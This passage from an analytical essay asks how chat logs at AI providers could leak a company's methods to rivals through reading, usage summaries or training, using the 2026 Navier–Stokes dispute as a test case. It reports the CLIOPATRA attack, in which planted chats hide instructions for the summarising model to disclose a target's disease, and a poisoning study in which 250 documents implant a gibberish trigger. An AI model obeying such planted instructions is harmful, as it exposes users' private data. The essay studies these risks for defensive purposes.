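If the pump maker's chats formed a group of their own, the group's title could reveal the method's central idea. In Clio, the model writes a title of up to ten words and is instructed to be as descriptive as possible. It could write "Predict pump bearing failure from vibration, temperature and seal age." The thresholds are less likely to appear in the title, because the small model has already summarized each chat in two sentences. But a rival might not need the thresholds once it knew to check the seal's age.

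Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that minimum group sizes and automated checks keep results from revealing information about "small groups of customers". These safeguards may not help a company whose 200 engineers use personal accounts, since Clio would count them as 200 separate users. Each additional engineer makes the company's pattern easier to see, as with the soldiers on Strava's map.

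Sampling gives the company better protection. Tamkin and colleagues sampled a million conversations for their main study of usage. A random million out of 10 billion would probably include at most one of the pump maker's 6,000 chats, and Clio would put it in a broad group about industrial maintenance. But an analyst can have a model filter the chats by topic first, as Anthropic did with chats about American politics before the 2024 election. Filtering for pump maintenance could isolate the company's chats cheaply, at an estimated $49 per 100,000 conversations that Clio processes.

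Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, but Anthropic also runs Clio on some business traffic to look for misuse. In safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the privacy grading and can trace results back to accounts, though only a few authorised staff have access.

### An attack on Clio

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* how an outsider could use a tool like Clio to read part of someone else's chat. They attacked a copy of the tool on their own computers, using invented medical chats mixed with real public ones.

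The attacker knows a target's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. The attacker writes a chat around these facts, so that Clio will group it with the target's chat, and hides instructions in it for the summarising model to report the disease. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits this chat 49 times. The group then reaches the minimum only if one more chat joins it, ideally the target's.

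The attacker could decline to guess when no description matched the known facts. With Qwen models running the tool, this attacker named a disease for 65 of 100 targets and was right 98 per cent of the time. With Claude models, it named a disease for only 17 but was right every time. The attack weakened as the pool of chats grew. Among 100,000 chats summarised by Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the disease from 2 per cent of the targets' chats.

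The researchers gave Clio's privacy grader 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score on the grounds that they contained no names or locations and that the symptoms were generic. A grader using these criteria would also pass a description of the bearing rule.

In a smaller test, the target chats were requests for help building an app and contained a company's name and a secret access key. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. The test favoured the attacker because the chats included an instruction to the chatbot to keep the key exactly as written, and the researchers left out the privacy grader. Still, it shows that a business secret can survive the summarising and grouping steps of such a tool.

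A rival that wanted a rule for predicting bearing failure could plant chats on that subject without knowing who had asked about it. Annamalai and colleagues did not try this. It would probably be harder than their attack, because a vague question would be grouped with many people's chats and the description would mix them together.

Anthropic has since given outsiders some access to Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which three institutions ran their own studies. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists them as a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Outside testers who audited the pilot could not reidentify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not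 consider that researchers, or people they know, might plant chats before a study. They had reported their attack to Anthropic, which commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and limits on access.

The attack did worse against URANIA, a differentially private tool of the same kind. With Claude models, its precision fell from 100 per cent to 48 per cent at ε = 25. But URANIA's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it gives no meaningful protection to a rule that 200 engineers repeat in thousands of chats.

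### OpenAI's study of 1,764 organisations

OpenAI's researchers used fixed labels instead of written summaries in *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise customers. Its main sample of workers' use contained 17,446,551 messages from 1,764 organisations, sent six months after each adopted the product. For 973 of these organisations, a program had labelled each message, about 8.7 million in total, with one of 60 tasks, such as data analysis or fixing code.

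The researchers used deidentified data and had programs classify the messages, so none of them read individual customers' messages for the study. They published only aggregate results and withheld any job title that appeared in just one customer's workspace. Because they counted organisations instead of people, this rule protects a company with an unusual job title.

The task labels could not reveal the bearing rule, even to someone inside OpenAI. A label chosen from 60 gives at most 5.9 bits of information, but specifying the rule takes about 21 bits, because it combines one of 1,140 possible sets of three measurements with one of 1,890 possible sets of thresholds. The program might label the engineer's message "scientific math and engineering computation", the same label it would give a student's physics problem that it didn't classify as homework.

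OpenAI could still learn a good deal about a single customer. The data contained an identifier for each organisation's account, and the researchers had to know which customers were public companies to match them with financial results. So employees could be deidentified while their employer remained identifiable. With task labels sorted by job title, someone at OpenAI could in principle notice that a company's lawyers had suddenly tripled their questions about regulation. That would matter for secrets that are valuable only when linked to a named company, such as a planned merger. The study reports nothing of this kind about any company.

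The researchers used a random sample of the public companies they had matched, to limit what readers could learn about OpenAI's own enterprise business. OpenAI evidently thinks that aggregate statistics can reveal commercially sensitive information.

In *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, a Fortune opinion piece, Chavez (2026) uses the study to argue that AI companies are taking their customers' know-how. OpenAI had promised that its models "don't learn from your usage", but Chavez replies that the company itself does. Chavez adds that OpenAI's contract lets it use deidentified, aggregated customer data to improve its products. This is a fair point about OpenAI's knowledge of its market. The study found, for instance, that early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, which is useful to a company deciding what to build next.

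But Chavez gives the impression that OpenAI matched all 17 million messages, sorted by task and job title, with their senders' financial results. The financial analysis used a separate sample of 417 public companies and compared their results with how much they used the product, not with what they used it for. (Chavez co-founded a company that sells privacy and consent software, so he benefits if businesses worry about this.)

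### Text that a model repeats word for word

A provider that only summarises chats can keep the results to itself, but a model trained on the chats will answer questions from anyone, including competitors. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak". The rival never sees the manufacturer's documents, but benefits somewhat from what the vendor's system learned from them. Contracts that give the customer ownership of its data, or require the vendor to delete it, don't solve this problem, because deleting the documents doesn't remove what the system has already learned.

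A model can leak a method most literally by memorising training text, which someone can then get it to reproduce. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some that appeared in only one document. Repetition within a document made memorisation much more likely. The largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce web addresses that occurred at least 33 times in one document. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appears once.

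The number of times a model must see a text before memorising it varies with the model and the text. Larger models memorise more, and an odd string of characters behaves differently from an ordinary sentence. But a model is unlikely to reproduce a single chat about bearings word for word.

Most of the pump maker's 6,000 chats would not count as repetitions either, because engineers put the same idea in different words. But if the company wrote a prompt that included the rule and its 200 engineers pasted it into every chat, the same text could appear in the logs 6,000 times.

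### Working out a rule from scattered hints

A model can also learn something that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Connecting the Dots*, using facts that a model had to piece together from many training examples. They gave Paris the codename City 50337 and trained GPT-3.5 on its distance or direction from other cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. They used only cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no single example gave away the answer, and added some error to the distances. When they asked the model what City 50337 was, it answered Paris.

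The training data had 5,045 examples for each of five hidden cities. Averaged over ten training runs, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food, though the training examples had mentioned neither. The model answered without any examples in its prompt and without first reasoning in writing.

Another experiment is closer to the bearing rule. The researchers trained the model on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, each under a meaningless name, with about 5,000 relevant examples per function. One function might divide by 3 and round down, turning 19 into 6. When they asked for a function's definition, the model could often write it correctly in code, but it struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. If engineers' chats showed only which pumps the company had flagged,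 and never explained why, a model trained on them would similarly have to infer the rule from the decisions.

The model did much worse without a name to connect the examples. In one test, the researchers mixed two unnamed functions in 6,000 training documents and asked the model which two of five possible functions they had used. It did better than chance but was usually wrong. Deidentification removes the pump maker's name from its chats, which could make its method harder for a model to learn. However, the chats would still share words such as "bearing" and "seal", which might connect them instead.

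These numbers are not minimum requirements, because Treutlein and colleagues did not test how few examples would be enough. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and today's models are far more capable than either. On the other hand, the researchers trained the models only on these examples. They expected the task to be harder with ordinary training data, where most documents are irrelevant, though they thought its greater variety might help.

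Later experiments tested related abilities. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can describe behaviour it has learned only from examples. For instance, a model trained to make risky choices would call itself a risk-taker, although nobody had told it that it was one. *Out-of-Context Abduction* tested the reverse. After training on descriptions of invented chatbots, GPT-4o could recognise at least one of them from samples of its replies. These results make it more plausible that a model could infer a company's rule from its engineers' decisions, but the researchers again used small, specially made datasets.

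### Learning from corrections

The engineer's correction could teach a model more directly. Suppose the chatbot writes a script that ignores the seal, the engineer objects, and the chatbot writes a second script that checks the date of the last seal change. A provider can then train the model to prefer the second script to the first. The model may include that check whenever anyone asks for a similar script, so a rival could get the central idea without knowing to ask for it.

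Corrections like this are common enough to be useful. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found explicit feedback in up to 30 per cent of the chats they checked by hand. They used a model to extract hundreds of thousands of examples from a million public conversations, and training models on these examples improved their replies. They measured general quality, so their results don't show that a model learned any particular user's technical knowledge.

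Written corrections carry much more information than ratings. The engineer's explanation contains the whole bearing rule, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives at most one bit. A model would need at least 21 ratings to determine the rule, and in practice far more, because most ratings have nothing to do with the thresholds.

### One chat or 6,000

The table shows what happens in two cases if a provider trains on a random share of its 10 billion chats. In the first case, one engineer types the whole rule in a single chat. In the second, nobody types the whole rule, but each of the company's 6,000 chats contains one of the rule's three conditions (vibration, temperature or seal age), with 2,000 chats for each.

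| Share of chats used for training | Chance that the single chat is included | Expected chats for each condition | Chance that all three conditions are included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 200 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 20 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.6% |

The single chat will probably never reach the model, and if it does, the model probably won't retain the thresholds after training on them once. The version scattered across many chats is much more likely to enter the training data. If the provider uses one chat in 100, that data will include about 60 of the pump maker's chats and all three parts of the rule.

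Sixty chats are far fewer than the 5,045 examples per city that Treutlein and colleagues used, and each city's examples made up a fifth of their training data. But the engineers' hints are much easier to use. The distance from Sydney to an unknown city means little until the model combines it with other distances, whereas "we only flag seals over 200 days old" is already a third of the rule. The model would only have to connect three statements about the same problem.

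The model would also have to reproduce the pump maker's conclusions rather than what everyone else says about bearings. If 60,000 of the provider's chats discuss bearing failure, then the pump maker wrote a tenth of them, and its view of the seal might stand out. If there are 6 million, the other users' advice would probably outweigh it. So a company in a small, specialised field may be at greater risk than one whose engineers work on the same problems as everyone else. Nobody has tested this on real chats, and the experiments so far aren't enough to estimate the odds reliably.

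### How much one customer matters

A provider could reply that no single customer noticeably influences a model. The pump maker's 6,000 chats are 0.00006 per cent of 10 billion, and the model would almost certainly score the same on every general test without them.

A small share of the training data can still determine how a model answers a narrow question, even though that argument is a good one about the model's overall ability. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the number of planted documents mattered rather than their share. The pump maker's rule would be harder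 to learn, because the planted documents all used a phrase that ordinary text did not contain, and because producing gibberish is easier to learn than a rule about bearings.

The provider's better defence is that it excludes business customers' content from training by default. The pump maker's exposure then depends mainly on how many engineers use personal accounts. If 5 per cent of the 6,000 chats come from personal accounts with training left on, 300 chats are still available, or about 100 for each condition. The exclusion also covers only training, not research such as OpenAI's study, in which all the messages came from Enterprise customers.

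None of the works discussed here documents a rival that gained a method from another company's chats. Brown's manufacturer is hypothetical, Chavez names no company that lost a method to a competitor this way, and the experiments used secrets the researchers made up. The Navier–Stokes dispute, discussed in the next section, concerns what a provider itself may have gained. A real case could easily go unnoticed, because a rival whose chatbot told it to check the seal would probably take this for ordinary engineering advice.

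## The 2026 Navier–Stokes dispute as a test case

One suspected case did become public, because the user could compare what he had typed with what the provider later published. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for most of a year on the equations of fluid flow with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its own AI had solved a famous problem closely related to theirs. Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model. Proving that the model wasn't trained on their work is also hard, partly because of deidentification.

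### Who proved what, and when

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with friction moves. The million-dollar prize question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and mathematicians see them as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

In a forced problem, something outside the fluid, such as gravity or a propeller, pushes on it. In an unforced problem, any blow-up has to come from the fluid's own motion. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions of the forced Euler equations can blow up, and OpenAI's agents proved the same for the forced Navier–Stokes equations. In both proofs the force is smooth, which is the difficult part, since an infinitely strong push could break any flow.

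The two sides agree on most of the dates. OpenAI's dates come from its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and the mathematicians' from a public statement by Buckmaster, which Willison (2026) summarises in a blog post of the same title. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds details from both sides.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
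|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their main results, including forced Euler |
| 22 August | They have a computer-checked proof |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours of a breakthrough and sets its agents to work |
| 5 September | The agents solve forced Navier–Stokes, after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer and contacts the pair |
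| 7 September | Buckmaster publishes the pair's results and his statement |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

OpenAI says it tried its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems because of rumours that two had been solved. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows four answers. Versions A and B say that the flow always stays smooth, and C and D say that it can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI gave the two pairs to separate groups of agents. It also set some easier problems, including the unforced Euler problem, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The team then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

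Buckmaster says OpenAI first told him that the model had received just the problem statement, and that he learned only during the call how much the team had done. He also asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. According to his statement, he was told that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training.

The public quarrel was mostly about credit. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and asked Buckmaster why he would ruin his career by going public. Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He has apologised for the remark about careers. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* points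 out that no independent process has tested either account. Both accounts concern conversations that took place after the agents had found the proof, so neither is strong evidence of where its ideas came from.

### What OpenAI has ruled out

In its 8 September announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was released, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company said that deidentified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

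The next evening OpenAI gave the New York Times a much stronger statement, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reproduces. The company said it could "say categorically" that Buckmaster's "Codex prompts over the last two months" could not have "influenced the system in any way, including training".

The statement covers the two months before 9 September, starting about 9 July. That includes the breakthrough of 15 August, the material a competitor would most have wanted. But if the project had been running for ten months, the statement leaves out the first eight. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's.

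Chavez reports a third version, from 10 September, in which OpenAI said an internal review had found that the prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". The quoted words contain no time limit, but Chavez paraphrases the beginning of the sentence, so it is unclear from the article whether OpenAI had extended its denial to the whole year.

A cut-off date would explain both the certainty and the two months. If no conversation newer than early July had gone into the model, OpenAI could rule out all of Buckmaster's later prompts without having to find them. It could not rule out older sessions that way, so the cautious statement of 8 September might still hold for them. (An opt-out that Buckmaster switched on in July would explain the wording equally well.)

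Buckmaster has claimed less than many of his supporters have. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data, and added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, had already struggled to get a clear answer from OpenAI. He and a colleague had spent months working on a problem in ChatGPT. After an earlier OpenAI announcement, he asked the company whether those chats had entered its training data and whether its system could access them while working on the proof. According to Notebookcheck, he received a one-line reply saying that this had not happened. Thom argues that the reply addressed only direct access, and he calls it dishonest in hindsight. A company can truthfully say that nobody opened a user's chats even if it trained a model on them.

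### Did anyone open the sessions?

The simplest suspicion is that OpenAI's staff or agents read the drafts. OpenAI stores conversations and has people read some of them, so this was possible, but little else supports it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. The agents could read only a stored copy of the internet.

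OpenAI's behaviour that weekend also suggests that it hadn't seen the drafts. Bubeck's first text message to Alpöge, a screenshot of which is public, offered him and Buckmaster "all the academic accolades" for the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI says it believed at the time that the two had also solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only afterwards that they had solved Euler, which anyone who had read the drafts would have known.

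The assurances still come from OpenAI, the company under suspicion, whose monitoring has failed before. TNW reports that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki, and that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on released products, not during evaluations. OpenAI says it did monitor the agents this time. A complete log of every person and program that opened the two men's sessions between 15 August and 5 September would settle the matter. Deidentification would not prevent this, because the log would refer to the original sessions, which are still linked to an account.

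### Did the model train on them?

Training on deidentified sessions is more plausible. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's usual training defaults also apply to Codex, but it is not publicly known whether the pair used personal or business accounts. Very few people discuss forced blow-up with a chatbot, so the pair's sessions could have made up a large share of the training data on the subject. As the previous section explained, a contributor's influence is likely to be greatest in a narrow field.

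The timing makes it unlikely that the model learned the main results this way. OpenAI began training the model 13 days after the pair obtained the results, and would have had to collect the sessions, unlink and filter them, and add them to the training data in that time. OpenAI could have added the sessions later, since training continued and the team gave the agents a newer version of the model during the effort, but then it would have had at most three weeks before the agents finished.

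OpenAI had months to process the earlier sessions. But by Buckmaster's account, the pair made slow progress for most of the year and spent much of it working through published papers and improving preliminary results. A model trained on those sessions might have become more likely to try the pair's approach without learning how to complete the proof.

OpenAI's result on the Euler equations is also weak evidence that the model was not trained on the pair's proof. Its agents solved the unforced problem, and Bubeck told reporters that they had used completely different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If the model had learned the pair's forced Euler proof, one might expect the agents to have produced something like it.

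The account settings would be the first thing to check. If both men had opted out of training from the beginning, or used a business plan that excludes it, OpenAI could show this without searching the training data. Otherwise somebody would have to search it.

### What the rumour gave away

Both sides agree that a rumour set off OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about whether it included the approach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and "were curious if ours could do it too", as Axios reports. OpenAI says it heard that problems had been solved, not how. Buckmaster suspected that it had also learned the approach, because he knew of almost nobody else trying to reach the prize through a smooth force and did not think a model would choose that route within days of reading the problem statement.

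The forced route is unpopular with some mathematicians. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* examines the objection that it wins the prize only through a loophole. But the forced versions, C and D, are in the official description, and OpenAI says it tried all four versions. A tip to work on the forced problem would have given the team one bit of information, namely which of two pairs to concentrate on, and could have saved at most about half the search effort. A tip that the solution extended a particular line of published work would have helped far more.

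The rumour probably helped mainly by suggesting that a solution was within reach. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing, and a company is more willing to do that if it believes somebody else has just succeeded. Chavez argues that knowing where someone is digging "is worth almost as much as the gold". That comparison better fits a lone mathematician who has to choose one problem for the next five years than a company that can work on many problems at once.

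A hint could also have influenced the team while the agents were working. The team encouraged groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect the most useful ideas, and passed them between groups. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed to the mathematics. But it takes much less expertise to recognise a rumoured approach in the agents' notes and give it more computing power.

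The team's internal messages from that week and dated copies of every prompt would show what its members knew and when they acted on it. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. The messages matter just as much, because a prompt may not show why someone chose it.

If the approach did spread by rumour, filtering chat logs could not have prevented it, because the information would have come from conversations between people. A research direction might not qualify as a trade secret anyway.

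### The method both teams had read

The two proofs would probably resemble each other even if no information had leaked, because both teams built on the same published work. Most researchers in the field had been using computer simulations to look for blow-up, but in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a technique that did not need them. By 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had used it to make a version of the Euler equations blow up under a rough force.

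Quanta Magazine describes the technique in outline:

1. Construct an infinite sequence of "layers", each a solution that does not blow up and that needs only a smooth force.
2. Combine the layers so that together they do blow up.
3. Work out what force the combined flow needs.

The published method fell short at the third step. Each layer's force is smooth, but the combined force may not be, and the prize requires a smooth combined force. Both AI-assisted teams found ways to keep it smooth.

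Buckmaster's statement credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's 166-page paper also places its proof in a line of research that includes their work. This helps explain why observers disagree about how similar the proofs are, since two proofs can share a strategy but carry it out differently. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different".

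The published papers do not explain how the agents kept the force smooth. The pair's drafts could have supplied only part of the method. The drafts contained a proof for Euler and an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so wherever the agents started, they had to complete the argument for the full equations themselves.

The agents' logs should show when they first opened the two Spaniards' papers and how they got from there to a smooth force. But nobody could read all the logs, because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 740 years without a break. An examiner would have to search for the first appearance of each important idea and read the messages around it. Even then, an idea the model had learned in training might look in the logs like one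 an agent had just come up with.

The rumour and the published papers are the best explanation so far, because together they explain most of what happened without any private data. The pair's older sessions could still have contributed to a lesser extent.

### Tracing an idea after the name is gone

OpenAI's first statement shows how deidentification complicates an audit. If the provider has cut the link between Buckmaster's sessions and his account, an auditor can't look them up under his name to find out whether a model trained on them. Buckmaster then can't prove that the company used his work, and the company can't easily rule it out.

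A search by content avoids this problem, because a filter that leaves the mathematics in the text also leaves a way to trace it. An examiner could:

1. choose distinctive passages from the drafts, such as unusual notation, an intermediate result or a mistake that the authors later corrected;
2. discard any that also appear in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers or elsewhere in public;
3. search the training data for exact copies, and then for passages with similar meanings;
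4. repeat the search with comparable drafts that nobody ever typed into a chatbot, to see how many matches arise by chance.

If the search found the drafts, it would prove they were in the training data, but not that the agents had relied on them. To test that directly, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the drafts, and even then a second run might fail for unrelated reasons. If the search found nothing, some doubt would remain, because OpenAI's first statement referred to data "derived from" the pair's usage. That could include ratings or answers that a trainer had rewritten, which could influence a model without containing a sentence from the drafts.

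People without access to the training data can test the model instead. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, measured how often OpenAI's models recognised paragraphs from 34 books. They averaged the results for each book and compared books that might have been in the training data with books that could not have been. Their score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen book from the first group is recognised more often than one from the second. A score of 50 per cent is no better than chance. O'Reilly cautions that the test does not show how OpenAI obtained a book.

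The test would probably work badly here. A few chat sessions provide far fewer paragraphs to average over than the hundreds in a book. Outsiders also could not query the model that found the proof, because it was internal. AI had written much of the pair's work, and an OpenAI model might respond to another OpenAI model's text as if it had trained on that text, even if it had not.

Anyone can compare the published proofs, though. Proofs of this kind often contain constants that the author can choose fairly freely, so matching values would be the same kind of evidence as a rival's matching thresholds for the bearing rule. The match would count for less if the values could have come from the papers both teams had read. A shared oddity that served no purpose in either proof would be stronger evidence, like the identical bugs in the software cases.

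The review OpenAI described on 10 September was internal. An outside examiner bound by confidentiality could repeat it, using the account settings, the cut-off dates and a search by content. Buckmaster and Alpöge could hand over most of their distinctive passages without harm, since they have now published the results. The pump maker would have to reveal its rule to the examiner to have it searched for, and would have no published proof from its rival to compare it with.

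## Measures that act on the method instead of the name

The pump maker can't have anyone search a provider's training data for its rule without revealing the rule, so it has good reason to keep the rule from the provider. Information in a provider's logs can reach a rival through reading, summary or training, and the table shows which of these routes each measure closes.

| Measure | Reading | Summary | Training | Main cost | How it fails |
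|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of training | Open | Open | Closed for new chats | None | An engineer forgets, or presses the thumbs-up button |
| Business contract that bars training | Open to a few people, in confidence | Usually open | Closed by default | Subscriptions | Engineers use personal accounts |
| Zero data retention | Closed | Closed, except for metadata | Closed | Approval, and sometimes the newest models | The provider makes exceptions |
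| Open-weight model in-house | Closed | Closed | Closed | Hardware and staff | Engineers go back to a better chatbot |
| Leaving the rule out of the question | Closed | Closed | Closed | Time, and worse answers | A follow-up message supplies it |
| Splitting the rule over several chats | Mostly closed | Open | Open | Time | The hints add up |
| Differential privacy for whole companies | Open | Limited | Limited | Accuracy | The provider doesn't know who works where |
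| Planted marker text | Open | Open | Open | Very little | It detects a leak but can't stop one |
| Deletion and unlearning | Closed from then on | Closed from then on | Mostly open | Retraining | The model has already learned the rule |

### Opting out and buying business accounts

Opting out is free, but each engineer has to choose it. If each of the 200 engineers has a 95 per cent chance of opting out, about ten will leave training on, and the provider can still train on their 300 chats. The chance that all 200 opt out is about 1 in 28,000.

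Providers exclude business accounts from training by default, and these accounts let the company decide for everyone whether chats are used for training. The contract can also add a duty of confidentiality. At an assumed €30 per engineer per month, the pump maker would pay €72,000 a year. Business accounts don't protect what an engineer types into a personal account on her own phone, so the company also needs a rule against personal accounts and some way to enforce it.

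### Owning the data and limiting what the provider learns

Business contracts usually say that the customer owns its data, but ownership alone doesn't stop the provider from learning a method from it. Suppose the pump maker's contract says that it owns everything it types, but also lets the provider use deidentified or aggregated data to improve its services. Once the provider removes Ellen Marsh's name from the message about the seal, the message is deidentified data. The pump maker still owns it, but the provider is allowed to learn the rule from it.

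Brown, who argued that anonymised records can keep their competitive value, thinks the parties should negotiate over what a system may learn. He traces that value from individual records to the categories a company uses, then to its general knowledge, and finally to an ability the vendor's system has acquired. The concept of ownership becomes less helpful at each step, because nobody can identify the pump maker's property inside a model's weights.

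A contract that limits learning would need terms like these:

- The provider may use the content only to answer this customer, and for listed purposes such as checking for abuse.
- The limit also covers whatever the provider derives from the content, including summaries, embeddings, ratings and labels.
- Any right to use aggregated data extends only to figures such as the number of messages, and not to their subject matter.
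- If the provider adapts a model to the customer's data, no other customer may use that model.
- These limits continue after the contract ends.

The third term matters most to the pump maker. Providers have a fair reason to want aggregated data, since they need to count messages to plan capacity and send bills, but they can do both without knowing what users wrote about bearings.

The limits should also cover documents that engineers upload for the chatbot to consult. Brown writes about "canonical documents", which set out what an organisation currently believes to be true, such as an approved procedure. The pump maker has good reason to upload its bearing procedure, because the chatbot would then take the seal into account. But that file contains the whole rule in its official wording, without the mistakes and incomplete statements that make chats harder to learn from.

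Small customers will rarely get these terms. Even a large customer would struggle to notice a breach, for the same reasons that a leak through training is hard to prove, so it should also ask for records of which datasets went into which model.

### Zero data retention and the Fable exception

Under zero data retention, the provider processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither, so nobody can later read, summarise or train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this, but an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warns that customers need separate approval and have no guarantee that the provider discards "reasoning data".

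Reasoning data is the intermediate text a model generates while working out an answer. For the engineer's script, it might restate all three thresholds. Fortune's concern is that a provider could interpret an unclear contract in its own favour, because this text is new material derived from what the customer typed rather than a copy or paraphrase of it. The pump maker can address this fairly easily by having the contract treat intermediate text as customer data.

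A provider can also change its retention rules for a new model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required every prompt and output to be kept for 30 days for safety purposes, on every platform that offered the model, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*. Anthropic's usual two-year limit for flagged chats also applied. The requirement reportedly overrode existing zero-retention arrangements (privacypointers, *The Fable 5 Shutdown*). A pump maker with such an arrangement would have lost it by switching to Fable 5.

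Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, during a dispute with the US government over export controls, but customers were still complaining about the retention change in September. If Anthropic keeps the data only to check for misuse, as it says, the change means that people could again read the chats, but the chats still wouldn't be used for training. A question about bearings is unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so the chance that anyone reads it is small. The bigger problem for the pump maker is that the provider may now have a copy that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

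### How companies responded in 2026

Right after Fable's release, Microsoft reportedly told employees that its lawyers were evaluating the new retention requirements. According to CX Today, this effectively restricted internal use of the model in the meantime. In September, Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia and the software company Palantir were among the businesses restricting their use of advanced models. Some companies also limit which tasks employees may use a model for.

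OpenAI and Anthropic answered that they don't train on enterprise content by default and make only limited use of metadata. The default addresses the concern about training, if customers believe it. The limits on metadata only partly prevent methods from leaking through usage summaries, because aggregating and anonymising usage data, as Anthropic does, hides individual users better than it hides a practice that a whole company shares.

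Some customers also worry about the providers as future competitors. Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to use the labs' products to stay in the race. But sending them all their intellectual property, he said, is "very uncomfortable" when the recipient "might be trying to replace you". (Wilson added that he was not scared of Anthropic and was enjoying Fable 5.)

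This kind of caution predates chatbots. Brown wrote in 2012 that IBM had restricted employees' use of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, because it feared that Apple might receive sensitive information and use it to improve the service.

Nvidia and Palantir also have a product to sell to worried companies. GamesBeat's *Nvidia cuts deals with Palantir, Anthropic and Firefly Aerospace* describes a Palantir product built on Nvidia's open models. It runs on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, and lets customers keep control of their data and models. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, is among the loudest critics of how AI labs treat customers' data. The restrictions at Nvidia and Palantir are therefore weaker evidence of a real danger than similar restrictions at a company with no rival product, although his company's interest doesn't make Karp wrong.

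### Running a model in-house

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. If the pump maker runs one on its own computers, no provider receives the chats, which closes all three routes from a provider's logs to a rival. Semafor reported in July that such models were rapidly catching up with the labs' products at a fraction of the cost.

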